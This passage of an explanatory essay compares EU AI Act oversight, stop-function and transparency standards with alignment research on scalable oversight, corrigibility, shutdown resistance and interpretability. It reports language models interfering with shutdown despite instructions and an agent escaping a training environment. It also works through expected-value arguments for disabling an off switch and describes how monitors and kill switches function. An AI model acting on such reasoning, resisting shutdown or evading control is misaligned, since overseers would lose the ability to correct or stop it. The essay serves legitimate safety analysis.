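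Discrimination is even harder to catch, since each decision can look reasonable by itself. The European Commission's JRC tested human oversight of discrimination with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a discriminatory AI or one programmed to be fair. They followed both equally often, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair system, but their own prejudices still influenced their decisions.

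In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation. This failure differs from the radiologists'. Training on automation bias might help someone who has overlooked a tumour, but it won't change the mind of a recruiter who thinks fairness is someone else's responsibility.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to lower performance where the AI was stronger and improve it where people were stronger.

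These experiments mostly measured accuracy, and a benefits office might reasonably accept slightly lower average accuracy to have someone who can stop a disaster. But the results make it hard to assume that adding a person makes a system safer.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies like Article 14 and argues that such rules can do harm. He cites experimental evidence that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies require. Yet the policies, he argues, reassure the public and let agencies adopt algorithms they could not otherwise justify. When an algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved its output.

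Green would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept much of the diagnosis. They warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do so. They propose a stricter definition of human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. Its effectiveness depends on how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By this measure, the overseers in the JRC experiment were not effective.

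The framework also spreads oversight across several layers. A radiologist who corrects one report performs real-time oversight. A developer who notices over many weeks that the system has become less accurate, and retrains it, performs systemic oversight. Compliance officers enforce legal and contractual obligations. This layering answers part of Green's objection, because patterns such as discrimination are easier to see across many files than in a single one.

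The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, so it has much in common with the seminar's own report. That report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk by Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz on when an overseer can be effective. The person needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. The radiologists had the power to reject a suggestion but failed to see that it was wrong, and the recruiters lacked the right intentions.

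Neither reply defeats Green's argument that agencies can satisfy the rules without good oversight, because both only explain what good oversight would need. In a talk at the same seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg said that the Act specifies little about technical design and leaves the choice of measures mainly to the provider. She also asked under what conditions oversight would count as sufficiently effective. If the final standard requires tests of automation bias with real users and sets a minimum result, those tests will provide some of the evidence Green wants. If it only requires a record that somebody ran a test, Green's criticism will apply to it too.

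### Scalable oversight

The research term also began with a shortage of human attention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), used "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an AI system when checking its behaviour takes too much time or money to do often. Researchers have since turned to a harder case, in which people can't judge the output however long they look at it.

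This matters during training because developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to get higher ratings. If the model writes a long analysis of a company's accounts, and the raters cannot tell a sound analysis from a convincing one with a hidden mistake, the training rewards both. Hiring more raters doesn't help if none of them can tell the difference.

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as one solution. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a person decides which one has won. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the person can reach the right answer even if they couldn't have found it alone.

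For example, in a benefit claim with 1,024 bank entries, one AI might state that the applicant's income for the year was €18,000, and the other might dispute it.

1. The first AI divides the entries into halves and gives a total for each, say €9,500 and €8,500. The caseworker checks only that these add up to €18,000.
2. The second AI chooses the half whose total it considers wrong.
3. The first AI splits that half again, and so on. After ten rounds, one entry remains.
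4. The caseworker compares this entry with the bank statement.

If the original total is false, at least one of the two halves must have a false total, and the same holds at every later split. An honest opponent who can add correctly will therefore always reach an entry that contradicts the statement. If the original total is correct and the first AI reports every subtotal honestly, the last entry will match. The caseworker needs only ten small additions and one lookup to settle a dispute over 1,024 entries.

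The 2018 paper generalises the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they need. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, if a single adviser supplies a proof. Two ideal debaters would let the same judge settle every problem in PSPACE, which most experts think is a far larger class.

Real arguments don't always split so neatly. After experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described in *Debate Update* how a dishonest debater can build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows it must contain a mistake but cannot find it. The bank example avoids this problem only because the honest opponent can compute every subtotal.

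Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested debate on people with strong opinions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Participants with either mainstream or sceptical views judged factual claims about COVID-19, either after two AI systems had argued opposite sides or with the help of a single AI adviser. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream views but only 4.7% for sceptics who had initially misjudged the claims. The result is encouraging for factual disputes, but the researchers already knew the correct answers, which an overseer of very capable AI would lack.

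Another approach is a chain in which each AI system, once trusted, oversees a stronger one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled this using four games between AI systems of different strength, including a debate and a contest in which one system hides a malicious backdoor in code and another looks for it. From the results, they estimated how often a chain would succeed if the final system were 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player with that advantage should win about ten of eleven ordinary contests. The estimated success rate was 51.7% for the debate and 10.0% for the backdoor search.

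Most of this work would not count as human oversight under Article 14, which concerns supervision while a system is in use. A provider that uses debate to train a better model has supervised it before release. The training might help meet the Act's accuracy requirement if the model makes fewer errors. To count as human oversight, the method would have to help the deployer's staff while the system runs.

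### Ten thousand files a day

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a day, and one caseworker can check 200 of them in eight hours, spending 2.4 minutes on each. Checking every claim would take 50 caseworkers. If the system gets 1% of the claims wrong, it makes 100 wrong decisions a day.

A random sample of 200 files will contain about two of the errors. If the caseworker recognises half of the errors in the sample, the office corrects one decision a day and leaves 99 standing.

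Suppose a second AI looks for suspicious files and flags 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and, by mistake, 120 of the 9,900 correct ones. The caseworker then has exactly 200 alerts to deal with.

| How the office chooses the 200 files | Wrong decisions among them | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2 | 1 | 99 |
| Flagged by the second AI | 80 | 40 | 60 |

With AI-assisted checking, the same caseworker corrects forty times as many errors but never sees 20 of the wrong decisions, and these may follow a pattern. If both AI systems misread foreign payslips, for example, the office could wrongly refuse the same group of applicants for months. Using 50 of the daily checks on files that the second AI had passed would find only about one such error every ten days. It would also leave 50 alerts unread each day, a situation where the draft's clause on overload would apply.

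The office's arrangements would probably count as all three kinds of measure under the draft. Rereading the random sample is retrospective review if it happens after the decisions take effect, when the office can still correct a wrong refusal by paying arrears. Holding the flagged files until the caseworker has read them is alert-triggered intervention. A supervisor who watches the refusal rate, perhaps separately for different groups of applicants, provides continuous monitoring. None of these categories requires a person to read the other 9,800 files. If all 10,000 files were biometric matches that the office wanted to act on, the Act's rule of two separate verifications would require 20,000 checks a day, or 100 people working at the same pace.

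It is less clear whether the second AI's work counts as human oversight. Article 14 requires natural persons to oversee the system, but it also mentions human-machine interface tools and measures that providers build in. Gaube and colleagues also allow technology to support the overseers. A commenter on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, suggests that conformity may not require a human to perform every oversight activity. The comment has no official standing, but it fits the text of Article 14. An AI that selects files for a caseworker is a tool for human oversight, but its approval of the remaining files with nobody involved is an automatic control.

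This distinction may make little difference to compliance, because Article 14 applies to the system as a whole and does not require a person to oversee each file, but it does affect what a provider has to prove. If the second AI flagged only 20 of the wrong decisions, the caseworker would correct ten a day instead of 40, but the list of oversight measures would not change. An assessor would notice the difference only if the standard required the provider to measure how many errors the AI and caseworker catch together.

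Researchers who study AI critics measure this. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a language model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers but also reported some that didn't exist. Human reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms. The second AI in the benefits office needs a similar test, because its alerts can cause automation bias too. A caseworker who has learned that most alerts are false may dismiss a correct one, or may stop worrying about files without an alert.

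Article 14 allows better methods, since its wording is general and a provider can justify measures that no standard mentions. The standard could be more restrictive in practice. If compliance with it depends on having an alert but not on the alert's detection rate, a provider who invests in a better checker gains no legal advantage over a provider who installs a poor one. Under the accelerated procedure, anyone who raised this problem during the 2026 enquiry may have to wait until the second version for a fix.

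## Stop functions in standards and corrigibility in research

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to give the people overseeing a high-risk system a way to stop it. With ordinary software, the main worry is that a stop button will fail because of a broken connection or a crashed program. Alignment researchers also worry that a capable system pursuing a goal may have a reason to keep anyone from using the button. They call a system corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, change it or shut it down.

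### What the standards require

Under Article 14(4)(e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The safe-state requirement matters most for systems that take actions. Suppose a supervisor stops a program partway through 300 benefit payments. If the program halts after sending a payment but before recording it, somebody may get paid twice when it restarts. To halt safely, it would have to finish or cancel the payment in progress.

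In CEN's draft on human oversight, the clause "Safe state transition" is the last of four intervention functions for a "designated person", after disregard, override and reverse. All four concern what that person can do, and no heading in the draft covers how the system behaves when the person tries to intervene.

The international committee's word for this is controllability. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), also known as TS 8200, inherits the definition from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. Controllability is the property of an AI system that allows a controller to intervene in its functioning, and a controller is an authorised human or another external agent. The specification sets two conditions:

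1. The system can show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, which then change its state.

A system that ignores a stop instruction fails the second condition, so the specification covers disobedience. It doesn't address whether the system has a reason to prevent the instruction from being given. ISO/IEC defines an "out of control state" as one in which the system "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". The listed causes include lost communication and limited resources. The list is open-ended, but the examples all happen to a system, and "cannot" fits a breakdown better than a system that works against its controller.

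The specification also treats a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI function and one that provides the control. This division is sensible for a credit-scoring model, which cannot affect its stop button, but it is less safe to assume for an agent that can run commands on the same computers as its controls.

In the underlying vocabulary, ISO/IEC (2022) calls a system autonomous if it can modify its goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. This definition links freedom from outside control to a change of goal, but researchers worry at least as much about a system that keeps its original goal and avoids shutdown to achieve it.

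"Controllability" already has another meaning in the car industry. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that ISO 26262 uses the word for the driver's ability to avoid harm by reacting in time, graded from C0 to C3. A driverless car has no driver to react, so they propose extending the term to the car's own fallback systems. Outside the car industry, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability give too little guidance on how people should interact with AI.

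### Why a fixed goal favours staying on

Suppose a program earns one point for each benefit claim it processes and has 100 claims left. There is a 10% chance that a supervisor will switch it off halfway. If the program leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95 points. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to process two claims, it can expect 98. A program that maximises expected points will therefore disable the switch, although nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation and it earns no points for staying on.

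*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the general argument to a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, who described self-preservation as a subgoal that serves most other goals. It also quotes a shorter version by Stuart Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky gave the opposite property its technical name in *Corrigibility* (2015). They set out four minimum conditions for a corrigible system:

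1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or creates new systems.

A working stop button is evidence for the first condition, at least when somebody has pressed it, but it provides little evidence for the others. A system that would obey any stop instruction could still mislead its overseers so that they see no reason to give one.

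The 2015 paper examined a fix that rewards the system for shutting down. If the program above expects 50 more points from continuing, the designers award it 50 for stopping. With 49, it would still gain by preventing the shutdown, and with 51 it would gain by getting somebody to press the button. At exactly 50 it is indifferent, so it has no motive to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. None of the solutions the paper considered met all its requirements.

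### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried making the machine uncertain about what people want. In their game, a robot is designed to benefit a human but doesn't know how much a planned action is worth to her. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

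Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because she allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. The gain of 4 equals the expected loss that the human prevents. The paper proves that if the human judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both a good and a bad outcome possible.

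The result depends on the human's decision carrying information. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and the robot would do better to act. Real people fall somewhere in between. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

This falls below 4 once e exceeds one third. The limit becomes much stricter as the robot grows more confident:

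| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Human error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

When the robot is 99% confident, a human who errs one time in thirty is too unreliable to wait for. At 100%, the robot gains nothing by waiting even if the human never errs, and any chance of error makes waiting worse than acting. This is a problem for using the idea on very capable systems, because they will often have good grounds for confidence.

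The mammography experiment gives a rough idea of realistic human error rates. Its very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. If humans in the game allowed good actions and blocked bad ones at those rates, waiting would be worth 4.4 at 80% confidence, barely more than acting. At the rates of the moderately experienced group, waiting would be worth 3.5, less than acting, so the robot would bypass the humans. Classifying an image differs from deciding whether to stop a machine, but the calculation shows that automation bias also weakens a machine's reason to wait for its overseers.

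Sometimes a machine should not defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. The extra uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to accept oversight but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

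### Objections and newer proposals

The original game assumes that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice depends on only five statistics. Even in this more general version, a robot that thinks highly of its plan and doubts its overseer's judgment still bypasses her.

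A deeper objection is that the machine may have no reason to defer once it has learned enough. In the game, the human's decision is the only new source of information about what she wants, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Alignment researchers call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that has learned everything it can from people has no more reason to defer to them, even if what it learned is wrong.

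A machine's model of human preferences could be wrong because of a programming error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey showed that mistakes in how designers represent those preferences can remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the true value of an action isn't among the possibilities the machine considers, it can't learn that value from human objections. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small, verified module, which is close to how a safety engineer would think about a stop button.

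People may also have less information than the machine. Suppose the overseer sees only a summary and puts the chance of a good outcome at 60%. On average the action is then worth −2 to her, so she sensibly blocks it. If the machine has the whole file, which shows that the action is worth +10, it gets 0 by waiting for her decision and 10 by acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that, with such differences in information, a machine may avoid shutdown even when it assists a perfectly rational human. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the machine defer less.

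Two proposals from 2025 try to make corrigibility independent of the machine's uncertainty. Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. For example, a program might process 10 claims in one hour or 20 in two, with a 50% chance of being stopped after the first hour. It could reduce that chance to 10%, but it would then process one fewer claim, whether it ran for one hour or two.

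| | Stopped after one hour | Runs for two hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Interferes | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An ordinary maximiser compares average results and interferes with the switch. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. Interfering would give it 9 claims instead of 10 in the shorter run and 19 instead of 20 in the longer one, so it leaves the switch alone. It remains useful because it still prefers more claims to fewer in a run of any given length. It is not yet known whether training can reliably produce such preferences in a large model.

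Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five separate objectives in this order: deference to people, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no amount of success at the task can compensate for a breach of deference. Nayebi proves that this works in the game with unequal knowledge and extends the guarantee to longer tasks. He also proves that, if an attacker can modify the agent, no procedure can decide in every case whether it will ever stop being corrigible. A standard therefore couldn't require a complete test of corrigibility for arbitrary software, but it could require one for limited cases.

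### Shutdown tests on language models

Language models don't come with a point score written by their designers, so researchers have had to test how far the argument about fixed goals applies to them. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them that a shutdown might come before they finished. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97% of runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown.

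The rates varied greatly with the model and the wording. Models interfered less when the instruction was clearer, and more when the text suggested they would never run again. They also obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) than in the user's message. This matters for compliance because the system prompt is the obvious place for a provider to put a rule about shutdown.

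Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputed the more alarming interpretation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated plainly that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped interfering, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Palisade later reported that some models, notably Grok 4 and o3, still sometimes interfered when Palisade clarified its own instructions.

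DeepMind's explanation seems better for most of these results, but it is less reassuring than it appears, because Omohundro's argument assumes only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a survival instinct. It is encouraging that the models' priorities changed when someone explained them properly, which would not happen with a fixed goal. Developers have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, so the percentages describe the models of 2025 better than those of December 2026.

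### A fast switch and a trained disposition

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have contained it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reported the delay in stopping it while US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches". Efforts to introduce a "kill switch" bill were already gaining momentum in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

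OpenAI announced a faster switch in November. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the new system tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The two times aren't directly comparable, since the 35 seconds exclude the time it takes to notice the problem.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model under supervision. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests computing power to produce more output, the system checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The stop is delayed because the system stores permissions for a short time before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system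 refuses all requests until Control Room is working again.

This last feature changes the incentives in the off-switch game. A robot that disables an ordinary switch can still act and get the value of its action. If disabling the switch also cuts off the robot's computing power, it gets 0, just as it would by switching itself off. Even a robot with a fixed goal then has no reason to disable the switch unless it might avoid detection, so the design also depends on the monitor.

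Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also works on the model's own behaviour, and says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. The constitution it published for its models in 2026 applies this to attempts to correct, retrain or shut them down, but allows them to object openly. The two companies differ only in emphasis, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests alongside containment and monitoring.

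Under a standard built on controllability, the switch would be much easier to credit than Claude's training. An assessor can start a job, give the stop instruction and time the result, and each step corresponds to something in TS 8200 or Article 14. Claude's training has no obvious place in a file on human oversight. A provider could cite it in the risk management file as a reason to expect fewer dangerous situations, but would still have to supply the stop function. Control Room itself would not count under Article 14 either, because it covers research jobs and the article covers high-risk systems in use. A provider would need an equivalent for the product it sells.

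Fast switches also have limits that a timing test won't reveal. An agent that performs one action a second can perform 35 before it stops. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that no local control can take back a message an agent has sent or a file it has published, and recommends requiring approval before such actions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that control can become difficult even while shutdown remains possible. If a hospital depends on a system for essential work, its staff may hesitate to shut it down even though the stop button works.

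### Should a product standard test dispositions?

Many standards engineers would say, with good reason, that standards shouldn't require corrigibility. An assessor can observe whether a system stops, but claims about its dispositions depend on training methods that outsiders can't easily check and on behaviour that may differ outside the test. Two laboratories should reach the same verdict on the same product, and nobody yet knows how to measure corrigibility that consistently. Most high-risk systems also don't need it. A model that turns an applicant's income and debts into a credit score has no way to interfere with its off switch, however it was trained.

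For agents, however, this reply supports a better functional test. Suppose an assessor stops an idle agent 300 times and it halts every time. If the trials are independent, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for idle agents. In Palisade's experiments, models interfered when a shutdown would have left a task unfinished. An assessor could therefore also stop the agent halfway through realistic tasks and record whether it halts and leaves the stop function intact. The verdict on the product would be the same whether the agent interfered out of something like self-preservation or because it misunderstood its instructions, although the provider would need to know the reason to fix the fault.

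Such a test would still miss a system that behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested, and it would provide little evidence about deception, the second of the 2015 conditions. But a provider would get some credit for training its agent to accept shutdown, because a better-trained agent would pass more often.

The committees could add a test designed for agents without changing the definition of controllability. ISO/IEC TS 8200 already requires a system to accept and execute instructions, and it has a clause on functional testing. The definition is therefore unlikely to lock in, even though it comes from an older document. Getting the test adopted may be harder, because committee members from companies that sell credit-scoring software have little reason to support it unless the standard exempts their products.

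## Transparency in standards and interpretability in research

A stop test shows whether an agent halts, but not why. Finding out why requires working out what the model computes between input and output, which is the aim of interpretability research. Transparency is the more common term in the AI Act and its standards, where it mostly refers to giving people information about a system. A bank can therefore have a full and accurate manual for a credit-scoring model even if nobody, including the developer, knows how the model produces its scores.

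### Official meanings of transparency

The European Commission's *Article 13*, in the official text as amended in 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, expected accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and maintenance.

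The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system lacks this ability can argue that it has nothing to describe. The general duty still applies, but a little information may satisfy it. For example, a loan officer can interpret a score of 620 if the manual says that about 4% of applicants with that score default.

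The international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines transparency as the property that "appropriate information about the system is communicated to relevant stakeholders". According to its notes, this information might include limitations, design choices and data sources, but some disclosures can violate security, privacy or confidentiality. The definition doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate.

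A separate standard, ISO/IEC 12792, lists the information in detail. According to DIN's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2026), it is already a European standard, with a German edition dated July 2026. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), sorts the information into four levels: the system's social and environmental context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The headings at the model level include the type of technology, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, its hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) and the computing hardware. A developer can fill in all of these without knowing what the model has learned, although the introduction describes this level as documenting "the internal functioning of the system", which sounds like interpretability.

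The draft also has a heading for access to internal elements. Such access is necessary for interpretability research but not sufficient. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but these are billions of numbers that mean nothing by themselves.

IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, takes a different approach. It grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each group of stakeholders, including users, the general public, certifiers and accident investigators. Winfield, Booth and colleagues described the draft in *IEEE P7001: A Proposed Standard on Transparency* (2021). For users, the levels were roughly these:

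| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Documentation with general principles and example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did |
| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if …?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs |

A manual is enough for level 1, but from level 3 upward the system has to explain particular actions. The draft also defined transparency as a transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action. Neither Article 13 nor the ISO/IEC definition mentions causes.

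These differences are typical of the field. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues) compared seven documents, including the AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989, and found that no two had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. Nearly all connected it with explaining particular outputs, but many did not call for disclosing the parameters a model learns in training. Only ISO/IEC 22989 did not explicitly name people who are affected by a system without using it, such as loan applicants.

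VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) introduces Article 13 with another definition of transparency, the "level of accessibility to the algorithm and data used". It comes from ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report on testing AI. By that definition, a bank that gives an inspector its code and data is transparent even if it has no manual. The technical report also defines interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying technology works. This is unusually close to the research meaning, although "technology" could refer to neural networks in general rather than to one trained model.

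The European meaning of transparency will probably depend on prEN 18229-2, the draft on the subject. CEN describes its content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance. Because the draft contains requirements, it could create a presumption of conformity, which a list of possible disclosures could hardly do alone. Transparency was previously in the same part as human oversight but is now in Part 2, which CEN had earlier reserved for accuracy and robustness. In November, the German catalogue entry for CEN's draft still had the old title above a summary about transparency. The entry dates the German draft January 2027, so the committee can still change its definition of transparency.

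### Explanations that leave out the real cause

In September 2025 the international committee published a specification on two terms related to transparency, ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), or TS 6254. In the introduction, the committee acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. The specification uses explainability as the umbrella term, meaning the property of an AI system that enables a given audience to understand the reasons for the system's behaviour.

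The ISO/IEC draft of March 2025 defines an explanation as the result of expressing reasons in a way that people can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a person understanding them. For example, a loan officer who reads "refused because of high debts" has received an explanation. If a colleague instead works out why the applicant failed by studying a short scoring table, she has formed an interpretation without being given an explanation.

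A model has "intrinsic interpretability" if its structure or content holds its decision criteria in an intelligible form. The scoring table qualifies, but according to a note, a structure of millions of parameters usually doesn't. Alignment researchers would agree about both, but they differ from the draft specification in what they want for models that don't qualify. The draft calls these models opaque boxes and allows post-hoc explanations, which come from analysing a model after training. This analysis may examine the internal computation, or it may cover only the relation between inputs and outputs.

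The draft also allows explanations that leave out the actual causes of a decision. A rationale names one or more causes that affected the decision. A justification only has to be sufficient for choosing that decision, "without assumption on the set of causes" that actually affected it. Putting either into understandable words produces an explanation. So a bank could explain a refusal by pointing to a low income, a sensible ground for refusal, even if something else had caused the model's decision.

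One of the draft's goals for explainability is to ensure that a decision was taken for the right reasons, and a justification can't ensure that. The draft's measure of "behavioural accuracy" can't either, because it compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the system's actual decisions. If the applicants with high debts in the test data are also the ones who send money abroad, "high debts" will predict the refusals perfectly even if the model ignores debt and penalises the transfers.

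### Tracing a computation inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to find the actual cause of a model's output. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which its layers transform one after another. A single number usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for combinations of numbers, called features, that each correspond to one recognisable thing. In TS 6254 and ISO/IEC 12792, a feature is instead a measurable property of an object, such as an applicant's income. A developer asked for "the model's features" in a compliance file will therefore list inputs, and an interpretability researcher reading the file will learn nothing about the model's internals.

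A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that finds features in the research sense. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each internal state x from as few of them as possible. If fᵢ is the strength of direction dᵢ, which cannot be negative, the training minimises

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many directions, and λ sets the balance. Take x = (3, 4) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three units of the first direction plus four of the second reproduce x exactly, with a total strength of 7. Five units of the third direction also reproduce x exactly, with a total strength of only 5, so the penalty favours this simpler description. If the third direction is strong only in texts about late payments, researchers will label it "late payment".

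A list of features still doesn't show how the model uses them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which works as follows:

1. Researchers train a dictionary that imitates part of the model's computation. It takes what enters a layer and predicts the results, using few features at a time.
2. For one prompt, they substitute the imitation for the original layers. They keep the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, and add a correction for whatever the imitation gets wrong.
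3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With attention fixed, a contribution is simply the feature's strength times the weight of the connection.
4. They drop the weak contributions and group similar features, which leaves a graph small enough to read.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or replace a feature, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

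The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may reach the same answer in a different way.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and the graph showed features for Texas active between "Dallas" and the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had evidently identified the state first and used it to find the capital.

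The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A version of a smaller test model built entirely from the dictionary chose the same next word as the original about half the time. The graphs don't explain the attention patterns, and understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a researcher hours.

In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe, a much simpler tool that learns one direction from labelled examples, did better than the autoencoder's features, including on messages unlike those used in training. The team then gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders still have some appeal because they might reveal something nobody expected,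 whereas a probe requires researchers to know in advance what to look for.

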